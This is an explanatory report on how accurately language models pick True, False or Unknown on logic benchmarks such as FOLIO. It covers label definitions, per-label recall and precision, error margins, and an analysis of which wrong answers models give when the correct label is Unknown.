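# How accurately language models choose True, False and Unknown on logic benchmarks

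## What do the labels True, False and Unknown mean, and how is accuracy on each one measured?

A logic benchmark is a set of test items that measures how well a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) reasons from stated information. In one common kind, each item consists of a few premises and a conclusion. The model has to assume the premises are true and use only them to decide whether the conclusion is True, False or Unknown. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the benchmark's label.

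Overall accuracy combines results on different tasks. To reach a correct True or False by reasoning, a model has to derive the conclusion or its negation from the premises. To reach a correct Unknown by reasoning, it has to recognize that neither can be derived, but it can also get Unknown right by just giving up. Measuring accuracy separately for each label can distinguish a model that guesses True or False when it should answer Unknown from one that answers Unknown whenever the reasoning gets hard, which overall accuracy cannot do.

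### The three labels

The definitions rest on entailment. Premises entail a statement when the statement has to be true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Write S for the premises and H for the conclusion. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, state the usual rule:

- True: S entails H.
- False: S entails not-H.
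- Unknown: S entails neither H nor not-H.

*FOLIO* (Han et al., 2022) includes a story with one conclusion for each label. Its premises list six types of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out five of the six types for him. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True because that is the only type left. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False because a premise directly contradicts it. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because no premise mentions Joey and the facts about Tom don't determine whether Joey is a wild turkey.

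A statement is therefore labeled False only if the premises prove its opposite. The labels also don't depend on real-world facts. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an item with the statement "doors are solids", which is true of actual doors. The correct label is False because the item's premises imply that doors are not solids.

The rule works only if the premises are consistent. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so every statement would be both True and False. With consistent premises, negating a conclusion swaps True and False but leaves Unknown unchanged. For example, if the premises don't settle whether Joey is a wild turkey, "Joey is a wild turkey" and "Joey is not a wild turkey" are both Unknown.

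### Open and closed worlds

Unknown means that the premises neither prove nor refute a statement. The label exists only under the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, such a statement counts as False. People make the closed-world assumption when they read a train timetable and conclude that no train runs at 3:15 because none is listed.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, built versions of their test data under both the open-world and closed-world rules. When neither a statement nor its negation can be proved, the open-world answer is Unknown, while the closed-world answer is False for a positive statement and True for a negative one. In the turkey story, the closed-world rule would make "Joey is a wild turkey" False and "Joey is not a wild turkey" True, though the premises don't mention Joey. A model that applies the closed-world rule to an open-world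 test will get exactly the Unknown items wrong.

### Why Unknown differs from the other two labels

A single proof of H is enough to establish True, and a single proof of not-H is enough to establish False. Anyone can check such a proof step by step. Unknown means that no possible proof reaches either H or not-H.

One way to establish that the answer is Unknown is to derive everything that follows from the premises. The ProofWriter system of Tafjord and colleagues adds one new consequence at a time to the premises until no more appear, then checks the list for the conclusion and then for its negation. If the list is complete and contains neither, the answer is Unknown. This is feasible because their items involve only a few individuals and properties, so the list stays short.

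A quicker way to show that H is Unknown is to describe two situations that fit every premise, one where H is true and one where it is false. Let Joey be a wild turkey in the first and a goldfish in the second. Valid rules of deduction never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the second situation rules out any proof that Joey is a wild turkey, and the first rules out any proof that he is not. Every Unknown item in first-order logic has such a pair because, by Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, whatever follows from the premises has a proof from the axioms of the logic. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) uses this theorem as the foundation of its benchmark. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a spatial reasoning benchmark with the same three labels, records both situations, as positive and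 negative completions, to justify its Unknown labels. It does not label a claim Unknown just because a particular fact is missing, since the remaining facts may still decide the claim.

How hard it is to be sure of an Unknown depends on the logic. Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "if". A finite set of statements allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so a program can check them all. First-order logic adds individuals, properties, relations, and the words "all" and "some", and no procedure can decide every case in it. A program looking for a proof that does not exist may search forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* lists three ways for such a program to stop: it finds a proof, it detects that there is none, or it runs out of resources, which does not establish Unknown. Han and colleagues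 avoided the problem by setting up their items so that their inference engine always returns an answer, provided it has enough time and memory.

A language model can also run out of resources, and its answer will not show that it did. Huang and colleagues separate genuine underspecification, where the premises leave the question open, from what they call epistemic Unknown, where the premises decide the question but the model answers Unknown because it is uncertain. Because both cases produce the same answer, views on how difficult the label is can conflict. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026), a study of syllogistic reasoning, suggests that Unknown may call for the hardest form of reasoning, since the premises neither validate the conclusion nor refute it. That is a fair description of what it takes to justify the answer, but giving the answer may take no reasoning at all. A model that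 falls back on Unknown whenever it is stuck will get many Unknown items right.

### Four benchmarks

Computer science students and researchers wrote FOLIO by hand, starting either from Wikipedia pages or from logical templates that they filled with everyday content. The benchmark has about 1,430 conclusions for 487 sets of premises, and each conclusion is labeled True, False or Unknown. Each sentence comes with a formula in first-order logic, and an inference engine checks the labels.

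A program generated ProofWriter's simple English sentences, such as "Kind people are young," from templates. The underlying logic is close to Datalog, a small language of facts and if-then rules. The open-world version has the labels True, False and Unknown.

Formal Logic Deduction (FLD) is a benchmark by Morishita and colleagues. A program builds proofs from the axioms of first-order logic and then fills them with random content, such as a hamburger that runs, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The labels "proved", "disproved" and "unknown" correspond to True, False and Unknown.

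JustLogic is also generated by a program, which chains together seven forms of argument from propositional logic. The program takes its sentences from GenericsKB-Best, a database of about a million general statements about the world, and combines them without regard to whether the result is factually correct. Chen and colleagues call the labels true, false and uncertain; "uncertain" means the same as Unknown.

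### Counting answers label by label

A confusion matrix is a table of counts with the correct labels as rows and the model's answers as columns. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the correct answers, and each other cell holds one kind of mistake. Most useful measures are fractions of these counts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the standard measures and notes that, with three or more categories, they apply to each category separately.

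Recall, which some papers call per-label accuracy, is the share of items with a given correct label that the model labels correctly. It is calculated along a row of the matrix. Precision is the share of the model's answers with a given label that are correct, and it is calculated down a column.

In this report, a missed Unknown is an item whose correct label is Unknown but that the model answers True or False. A false Unknown is a determinate item, one whose correct label is True or False, that the model answers Unknown.

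Suppose that two invented models, A and B, take a test with 100 items of each label, with these results:

| Correct label | A answers True | A answers False | A answers Unknown | B answers True | B answers False | B answers Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| False | 10 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| Unknown | 30 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| All items | 120 | 110 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 160 |

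Each model answers 210 of 300 items correctly, an accuracy of 70%, but they make different errors. Model A answers True or False too often. It misses half of the Unknown items, labeling 30 True and 20 False. Model B answers Unknown too often. It misses only 10 Unknown items but wrongly answers Unknown on 70 True or False items, against 20 for model A. To improve, model A would have to get better at recognizing when the premises are insufficient, while model B would have to find more of the proofs that exist.

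It helps to set beside them a third model that does not read the items and answers Unknown every time.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 33% |
| Recall on True, and on False | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Recall on Unknown | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Precision on Unknown | 71% | 56% | 33% |
| False Unknowns, as a share of determinate items | 10% | 35% | 100% |
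| Unknown answers, as a share of all answers | 23% | 53% | 100% |

A model with no ability can get perfect recall on Unknown by always giving that answer. High recall on Unknown is therefore not evidence of skill unless it is reported with precision, or at least with the share of all answers that were Unknown. Real models come close enough to this extreme for it to matter. Huang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FOLIO's formulas with a prompt that left no room for written reasoning. The model correctly labelled 81% of the Unknown items, but it answered Unknown to 75.5% of all items.

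Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. For Unknown, F1 is 0.59 for model A, 0.69 for model B and 0.50 for the model that always answers Unknown. Anglin warns that F1 on its own can hide high precision with low recall, or the reverse. Here it also puts the model that always answers Unknown not far behind model A.

Some of these measures depend on the mix of labels in a test. FOLIO's test set has 87 True items, 78 False and 61 Unknown. If models A and B made errors there at the same rates as in the invented test, model A's accuracy would be about 72% and model B's about 68%, because FOLIO has a smaller share of the items that model B is good at. Precision on Unknown would fall to about 65% for model A and 49% for model B. Recall and the share of determinate items wrongly labelled Unknown would not change, so they are safer than accuracy and precision for comparing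 results across benchmarks.

### How much of a difference is chance

A measured recall is an estimate. The quantity of interest is the recall that the model would show on an unlimited supply of similar items, and a test contains only a sample of them. For a recall p that rests on n items, the textbook 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Anglin stresses that n here is the number of items with the label in question, not the size of the whole test. FOLIO's test set has 226 items, but only 61 are Unknown. With a recall of 50%, the square root is 0.064 and the margin is about 12 points either way, so the result is compatible with a true recall of about 38% to 62%.

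Comparisons between labels are even less certain, because each recall has its own margin of error. If a model's recall on FOLIO's test set is 60% on True and 50% on Unknown, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so this result alone does not show that the model is worse at Unknown.

The textbook formula works poorly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 61 Unknown items right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many small tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which behaves roughly as if the sample had four more items, two right and two wrong. For 61 out of 61,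 the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%. When accuracy is near 50%, it hardly differs from the interval given by the textbook formula.

Bowyer and colleagues also note that the formulas assume items are independent. Questions about the same passage often are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. FOLIO has on average about three conclusions for each set of premises. If errors cluster within these sets, its 61 Unknown items carry less information than 61 unrelated ones would, and the 12-point margin is too small.

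Benchmarks generated by a program can be any size. The test set with ProofWriter's longest proofs has about 8,000 questions that have no proof, which gives a margin of about 1 point. A researcher who runs a model on just 100 of them gets a margin of about 10 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that error bars were still largely missing from question-and-answer tests of language models, but Chen and colleagues report Wilson intervals for JustLogic. When a paper gives no error bars, readers can work out a rough margin from just the number of items with each label.

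## On FOLIO, is Unknown the label models get wrong most often?

Most models up to 2024 got Unknown wrong most often. The most detailed FOLIO results cover 16 of them, and 13 had their lowest recall on Unknown when they read the problems in English. The other three had their lowest recall on False, though for two of them the gap is small enough to be due to chance. All 16 had their highest recall on True. There is much less evidence on newer models that reason at length before answering, and almost none of it comes from FOLIO.

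### The FOLIO paper's own results

Han and colleagues compared how two models did on each label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, by training it further on FOLIO's 1,001 training items. They did not fine-tune GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but included eight solved examples in its prompt. On the 226 test items, RoBERTa-large scored 62.1%, and GPT-4 averaged 64.2% over five different sets of examples. Answering True every time would score 38.5%, and computer science students who knew first-order logic scored 96%.

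The paper presents a confusion matrix for each model and draws the same conclusion from both: the models do significantly better on True items than on False or Unknown ones, and they answer True more often than either other label. It gives accuracy on the False and Unknown items combined as 61.9% for the fine-tuned model and 54.0% for GPT-4. The test has 139 such items and 87 True ones, so simple subtraction gives each model's accuracy on True:

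| | RoBERTa-large | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on all 226 items | 140 | 145 |
| Correct answers on the 139 False and Unknown items | 86 | 75 |
| Remaining correct answers, on the 87 True items | 54 | 70 |
| Accuracy on True | 62% | 80% |

GPT-4's figures fit the paper's conclusion, but RoBERTa-large's do not. It comes out equally accurate on True items and on the rest.

This is only a guess, but both models would fit if the paper had printed the two percentages in the wrong order. RoBERTa-large would then have 75% on True and 54% on the rest, and GPT-4 would have 68% and 62%. With so few items, the gap between True and the rest has a margin of error of about 12 points. Whether or not the percentages were swapped, one of the two models is clearly better on True than on the rest, and the other's advantage is too small to distinguish from chance.

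The combined percentages also don't show how the models did on Unknown alone. GPT-4's 75 correct answers could be for all 61 Unknown items and 14 False ones, or for 75 False items and no Unknown ones.

GPT-4 made mistakes in both directions in the paper's worked examples. In one story, the premises are that a moth is not a butterfly, that butterflies have thin antennae, and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. GPT-4 answered True to "Cerura vinula does not have thin antennae", but the correct label is Unknown because the premises don't rule out moths having thin antennae too.

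In another story, a chain of premises leads from good time management to efficient work, then to better performance, then to more chances of promotion. James does not have more chances of promotion, so he cannot be good at time management. The statement "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is therefore False, but GPT-4 answered Unknown. RoBERTa-large got this question right and the moth question wrong.

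### Sixteen models on the same items

*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) gives full counts for 16 models on FOLIO. The paper is mainly about a benchmark that Karia and colleagues built, in which a model translates a formula into English and back, and a program checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. They ran FOLIO to find out whether scores on their benchmark predict scores elsewhere.

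The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, has about 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest with a published size, Llama-3-70B, has 70 billion. The other models include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. The prompt contained instructions to reason step by step (chain-of-thought) and then answer True, False or Uncertain, but no solved examples. Each model answered the items twice, once as English sentences and once as first-order formulas.

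These are the results with English sentences for seven of the models:

| Model | Recall: True | Recall: False | Recall: Unknown | Precision: True | Precision: False | Precision: Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 79% | 59% | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81% | 71% | 66% | 76% | 71% | 70% |
| Llama-3-70B | 86% | 67% | 54% | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| Phi-3-medium | 76% | 61% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 61% |
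| Granite-3.0-8B | 73% | 46% | 57% | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 62% | 27% | 60% | 51% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 22% | 8% | 41% | 37% | 36% |

Recall was lowest on Unknown for 13 of the 16 models, sometimes by a wide margin. The other three, Phi-3-medium, Granite-3.0-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had their lowest recall on False, though Gemma-2-9B's scores were close, at 57% on False and 58% on Unknown. GPT-4o, the most accurate model overall, got 75% of all items right. Unknown items made up about a third of its test but 665 of its 1,246 errors, or 53%.

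A model can get high recall on True just by answering True often. Llama-3.2-1B answered True 76% of the time, and its recall was 80%, close to GPT-4o's 86%. But only 41% of its True answers were right, little better than if it had answered True every time, since 39% of the items were True. GPT-4o's True answers were right 80% of the time.

### Reluctance to answer Unknown

GPT-4o missed 41% of the Unknown items, but when it answered Unknown, it was right 77% of the time. It underused the label, answering Unknown 1,230 times although that was the correct answer 1,617 times. It overused the other two labels, False more than True.

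Recall divided by precision shows how far a model overuses or underuses a label, because it equals the number of times the model gave the label divided by the number of items where that label was correct. For Unknown, this ratio is about 0.76 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.11 for Granite. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore answered Unknown less than half as often as it should have, while Granite answered it too often.

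This ratio largely predicts which label has the lowest recall. Eleven of the 16 models answered Unknown less often than it was correct, and all 11 had their lowest recall on Unknown. The other five answered Unknown at least as often as it was correct, and three of them had their lowest recall on False. A model that answers Unknown more often gets more of the Unknown items right but gets some of the False ones wrong.

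Reluctance to answer Unknown is only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, Unknown should have about the same F1 as the other labels, because F1 penalizes overuse as well as underuse. Calculated from the published counts, GPT-4o's F1 is 0.83 on True, 0.73 on False and 0.67 on Unknown. Fifteen of the 16 models have their lowest F1 on Unknown, including Phi-3-medium and Gemma-2-9B. The exception is Granite, with 0.54 on Unknown and 0.53 on False. F1 tends to be lower for rarer labels, but that cannot account for the result, because Unknown items outnumbered False ones in this test.

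Precision was lowest on Unknown for ten models and on False for six, including all three OpenAI models. Those three were less likely to be right when they answered False than when they answered Unknown, mainly because many of their False answers were to Unknown items. The next section examines this pattern.

### How firm the ranking is

Each model gave about 5,000 answers, but FOLIO has only about 1,430 conclusions, so the counts must include repeated attempts at the same items. Each model most likely went through FOLIO's training set of 1,001 items five times. GPT-4o-mini's answers to the English version add up to 5,005, which is five times 1,001. Its totals for each label are also divisible by five, and dividing them gives 388 True items, 289 False and 324 Unknown.

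Five answers to the same item carry less information than five answers to different items. If a model always gave the same answer to the same item, its 1,620 answers to Unknown items would carry only as much information as 324 independent answers. A recall of 59% would then have a margin of error of about 5 points instead of 2, and the difference between recall on False and recall on Unknown would have a margin of about 8 points.

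By that cautious standard, nine of the 13 models are clearly worse at Unknown than at False. The gaps for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen-2.5-14B are too small to be sure of. Of the three exceptions, only Granite is clearly worse at False, by 11 points. Even these margins of error may be somewhat too narrow, because FOLIO pairs each set of premises with several conclusions.

If the items did come from FOLIO's training set, some models may have been trained on them, because FOLIO's items and labels have been public since 2022. That would raise those models' scores, possibly more for some labels than for others.

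The label-by-label tables also leave out responses in which Karia and colleagues' program found no final answer. Those responses count as wrong in each model's overall score. Llama-3.2-1B's counts add up to 4,506, about 500 short, and its overall score is 36%, although 40% of its answers in the table are correct. Counting the missing responses as wrong would lower its recall to about 73% on True, 19% on False and 7% on Unknown. The tables omit far fewer responses from the other models, at most about 3%. With English input, counting the missing responses as errors does not change the weakest label for any of the 16 models.

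### Formulas in place of sentences

Formulas remove the ambiguities of English, so they might seem to make the task easier. For these models they mostly made it harder. The same seven models had these results:

| Model | Recall: True | Recall: False | Recall: Unknown | Precision: Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 85% | 64% | 61% | 69% |
| Llama-3-70B | 86% | 57% | 49% | 68% |
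| Phi-3-medium | 73% | 48% | 63% | 54% |
| Granite-3.0-8B | 74% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 50% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 18% | 8% | 34% |

True again had the highest recall for all 16 models. Unknown had the lowest for 11 models, and False had the lowest for the other five, which were the same three as before plus Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. For two of the 11, recall on Unknown was only slightly lower than on False. Llama-3.1-8B had 45.6% on Unknown and 45.8% on False. Yi-1.5-34B was about 1 point lower on Unknown than on False, and False would become its weakest label if the missing answers counted as errors.

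The main change was in recall on False, which fell for every model, by an average of 9 points. Recall on True fell by an average of about 1 point, and recall on Unknown rose for some models and fell for others. So False became the weakest label for two more models mainly because their recall on it fell.

Han and colleagues checked FOLIO's labels with a compact inference engine from a Stanford course. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) compares the labels with results from Z3, a widely used automatic solver, and finds that the two disagree on 18% of the items, mainly because of errors in the formulas. The paper attributes a smaller part, 2%, to background knowledge that the premises leave out. The story about James has this kind of gap, because its rules apply to employees but no premise states that James is one.

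The example that Karia and colleagues print with their prompts, a story about caffeine and a person called Rina, has an error in one formula. The English premise is that nobody who wants to avoid addiction to caffeine is unaware that it is a drug, which means that everyone who wants to avoid addiction is aware. The formula leaves out one of the negatives, so it means that everyone who wants to avoid addiction is *not* aware.

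This small slip can change a label. Consider the statement "Rina is unaware that caffeine is a drug". The other premises imply that if Rina regularly drinks coffee, she is dependent on caffeine, so she is a student, so she is unaware. If she does not regularly drink coffee, she must be someone who does not want to be addicted. In that case she is aware according to the English premise, but unaware according to the formula. The statement is therefore Unknown in English and True in the formulas. (The conclusion that FOLIO actually asks about in this example is True either way.)

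A model that reasoned perfectly from formulas with an 18% mismatch would score only about 82%, so the formula results measure reasoning ability less reliably than the English ones. But wrong formulas alone don't explain why recall fell so much more on False than on True, since a wrong formula can break the proof of a True conclusion just as easily.

Training on formal notation may change how it affects performance on each label. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* includes results for Flan-T5, an older Google model, fine-tuned on a variant of FOLIO called FOLIO-KR. After fine-tuning, the compact logical notation CLIF improved performance on False instead of reducing it. The paper's hypothesis is that compact notation favors refutation (answering False), so part of the gain may come from the model answering False more often. On Unknown, English and CLIF together worked better than the other notations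 for both the small and large versions of the model.

Annotation errors also affect the English results. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a mislabeled training item in which the formula for one premise is wrong, and lists six others with similar problems. When a label is wrong, even a model that reasons correctly from the English text is marked wrong. Seven items are too few to produce gaps as large as GPT-4o's 20 points between False and Unknown, but the list may not be complete.

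### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in these tables date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model, a newer type trained to reason at length before answering. Karia and colleagues list o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, among the models in their study, but it is not in their FOLIO tables. A brief search found no label-by-label FOLIO results for reasoning models from 2025 or 2026.

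*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, answered 99 of 107 FOLIO items correctly when it worked in ordinary text. The paper sorts the items into only two classes, so it gives no separate result for Unknown. R1 got 60 of 66 positive items (91%) and 39 of 41 negative items (95%) right. The difference means little with so few items, but R1 shows no sign of the large advantage on True that the older models had.

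Two other studies used recent models but provide only limited evidence here. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but without written reasoning. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) used one model's mistakes to write better instructions for it. The first common error listed in the resulting FOLIO prompt for GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model from 2025, is answering False when the premises merely fail to prove the conclusion. This suggests missed Unknowns were still a noticeable problem for this model, though the prompt gives no counts.

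The nearest results for 2026 reasoning models come from a different test. *QMFOL* (2026) reports F1 for each label on program-generated problems in monadic first-order logic, which deals with properties of individuals but not with relations between them. As on FOLIO, most of the models did worse on False and Unknown than on True, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting did about equally well on all three.

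With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 had one of the most uneven results in the study. Its F1 was 62 points lower on False than on True. Reasoning is probably why it improved at the high setting, since both settings use the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also uneven, but it was weakest on Unknown, where its F1 was 20 points lower than on True.

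## When the right answer is Unknown, do models wrongly say True or False?

Models make both errors. On FOLIO's English problems, the 16 models from the last section answered True to 56% of the Unknown items they missed and False to the other 44%. Most models divided their errors fairly evenly. The main exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answered False nearly twice as often as True. True's share of these errors rose to 62% when the problems used formulas instead of sentences.

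### The split for each model

When the right answer was Unknown, the models wrongly answered True more often than False, according to the confusion matrices of Karia and colleagues. On the English problems, they answered True 7,683 times and False 6,059 times, so True made up 56% of the 13,742 errors. With formulas, they answered True 8,911 times and False 5,350 times, which puts True at 62%.

| Model | English: answered True | English: answered False | Share True | Formulas: answered True | Formulas: answered False | Share True |
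|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 255 | 488 | 34% | 224 | 420 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 246 | 419 | 37% | 329 | 359 | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 266 | 276 | 49% | 377 | 253 | 60% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 357 | 359 | 50% | 466 | 331 | 58% |
| Phi-3-medium | 310 | 289 | 52% | 365 | 226 | 62% |
| Ministral-8B | 583 | 532 | 52% | 692 | 464 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 620 | 562 | 52% | 756 | 525 | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 477 | 413 | 54% | 674 | 396 | 63% |
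| Granite-3.0-8B | 382 | 316 | 55% | 530 | 325 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 435 | 352 | 55% | 575 | 289 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 378 | 289 | 57% | 397 | 268 | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | 419 | 319 | 57% | 576 | 248 | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 525 | 387 | 58% | 503 | 335 | 60% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 497 | 346 | 59% | 476 | 282 | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 824 | 477 | 63% | 829 | 392 | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,109 | 235 | 83% | 1,142 | 237 | 83% |
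| All 16 | 7,683 | 6,059 | 56% | 8,911 | 5,350 | 62% |

In English, 12 of the 16 models wrongly answered True more often than False when the right answer was Unknown, but the preference for True is weaker than that makes it seem. The two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, missed so many Unknown items that they gave a quarter of all the wrong True answers. The other 14 models gave 5,750 wrong True answers and 5,347 wrong False answers, so 52% of their errors were True.

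Some of these differences could be due to chance. To be cautious, we can count the five probable attempts at each item as one, which leaves GPT-4o with about 133 independent missed Unknowns instead of 665. Its 37% True share then has a margin of error of 8 points, so it is still clearly below half, as is GPT-4o-mini. By the same standard, only Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Yi-1.5-34B and (barely) Mistral-7B favored True. The results of the other ten models are compatible with an even split.

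Formulas had a more consistent effect. The share of True rose for all 16 models, though by less than a point for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. With formulas, 14 models favored True, all by more than the cautious margin, while GPT-4o was close to even and GPT-4o-mini still favored False.

Some of those extra True answers may have been correct for the formulas the models read. An error in a formula can make an Unknown statement True, as in the story about Rina and caffeine.

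### Do models just prefer to say True?

A model might answer True to Unknown items only because it answers True too readily to everything. The determinate items offer a way to check. A model with a general preference for True should answer True to False items more often than it answers False to True items. These are the results for the English problems:

| Model | False items answered True | True items answered False |
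|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 178 of 1,442 (12%) | 125 of 1,939 (6%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 162 of 1,445 (11%) | 187 of 1,940 (10%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 366 of 1,441 (25%) | 281 of 1,929 (15%) |
| Phi-3-medium | 222 of 1,436 (15%) | 153 of 1,931 (8%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 263 of 1,443 (18%) | 101 of 1,939 (5%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 931 of 1,291 (72%) | 235 of 1,760 (13%) |
| All 16 | 5,047 of 22,796 (22%) | 2,916 of 30,679 (10%) |

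The first percentage is higher for all 16 models, although GPT-4o-mini's difference is small enough to be due to chance. The overall gap is wider with formulas (27% against 9%), which fits the shift towards True on Unknown items.

The comparison is not quite fair, because False items may be harder and so produce more errors of every kind. Looking only at the wrong answers removes most of this problem, and a smaller bias toward True remains. When the models got a False item wrong, they answered True 54% of the time and Unknown otherwise. When they got a True item wrong, they answered False 41% of the time.

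A general bias towards one answer can explain the errors of Llama-3.2-1B, which answered True to most items whatever their label, but not those of GPT-4o, which leaned towards True on items labelled True or False and towards False on Unknown items. GPT-4o answered False to only 6% of True items but to 26% of Unknown items. Phi-3-medium, like GPT-4o, was about twice as likely to call a False item True as to call a True item False, yet when it missed an Unknown item, it answered True about as often as False. So GPT-4o's errors towards False must have a cause that operates mainly when the premises don't settle the answer.

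These errors also explain why the three OpenAI models had such low precision on False. GPT-4o wrongly answered False 544 times, and the right answer was Unknown in 419 of those cases (77%). The share was 72% for GPT-4o-mini and 67% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### From "no evidence" to False

The counts don't show how a model arrived at its answer, but published examples of GPT-4's reasoning suggest how a model can answer False when the right answer is Unknown. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-4's mistakes on FOLIO when it reasoned in ordinary text. One common mistake was to reason towards uncertainty and then answer False.

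In one example, the premises are that some mammals have teeth, that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and that humans have teeth. The conclusion is that platypuses are reptiles. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the premises gave no evidence for this, but then answered False. In another example, the premises are that vacuums suck, that vampires suck, and that space is a vacuum. The conclusion is that space is a vampire. GPT-4 wrote that not everything that sucks is a vampire and that there was no reason to believe space is one, but again answered False. In both cases the reasoning supports Unknown, and only the last step is wrong.

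Everyday English may encourage models to treat an unsupported claim as false, since people often say "that's false" when they mean that nobody has backed a claim up. The prompt used by Karia and colleagues doesn't define the three answers, so it would not have corrected this reading. Solved examples don't always prevent the mistake either. GPT-4 still made it when Olausson and colleagues gave it eight examples, chosen to cover all the labels.

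The same step can also produce a wrong answer when the right answer is True. In another of their examples, the conclusion "Rose is a human or Jerry is a manager" is True because the premises imply that Rose is human. GPT-4 missed this inference and treated her being human as uncertain. It then established that Jerry is not a manager and answered False. But an "or" statement with one false part and one uncertain part is itself uncertain, so even on GPT-4's own reasoning the answer should have been Unknown.

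Newer models make a similar unjustified inference. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models about things missing from a record. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, given a list of titles without that phrase. The answer is no if the list is the complete index for the conference, but Unknown if it shows only the top 20 search results.

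With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B answered with a definite no on 37% of the Unknown items, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41% and Gemma-4-12B on 76%. When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rates fell to 28%, 12% and 25%. Treating missing evidence as a no is therefore still a common error in some 2026 models. The test allows only a definite no or Unknown, so it can't measure how often the models would have wrongly answered True.

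A model may make this error because it doesn't know whether to treat missing facts as unknown or as false. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) removed that doubt by stating the rule in the prompt. Under the open-world rule, which treats missing facts as unknown, the six models tested scored between 87% and 100%. The right answer is Unknown for three fifths of those items, so even in the worst run a model missed no more than about a fifth of the Unknowns.

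The models had more trouble with a mixed rule, under which missing facts count as false for some listed properties and as unknown for the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 always answered Unknown when that was correct, but they also often answered Unknown when the rule called for False. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made errors in both directions, and were right only 31% and 52% of the time, respectively, when the correct answer was Unknown. So the stronger models don't always answer False when evidence is missing, and clear instructions can even make them answer Unknown too often.

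### Mistakes that end in True

The simplest example is the moth story from the last section, in which butterflies have thin antennae and GPT-4 accepted that *Cerura vinula*, a moth, does not. This looks like the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not B" from "if A, then B" and "not A". By the same reasoning, cats don't have four legs, since dogs have four legs and cats are not dogs.

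Han and colleagues print only GPT-4's answer, not its reasoning, so we can only guess that the fallacy led it to answer True. It may instead have assumed that anything the premises don't mention is false, and they never mention a moth with thin antennae. Or it may have relied on its knowledge of the species, which has feathery antennae. GPT-4 correctly answered Unknown for another conclusion from the same story, "Cerura vinula is a pest". The premises say that some moths are pests, which may have made it easier to see that this one might or might not be.

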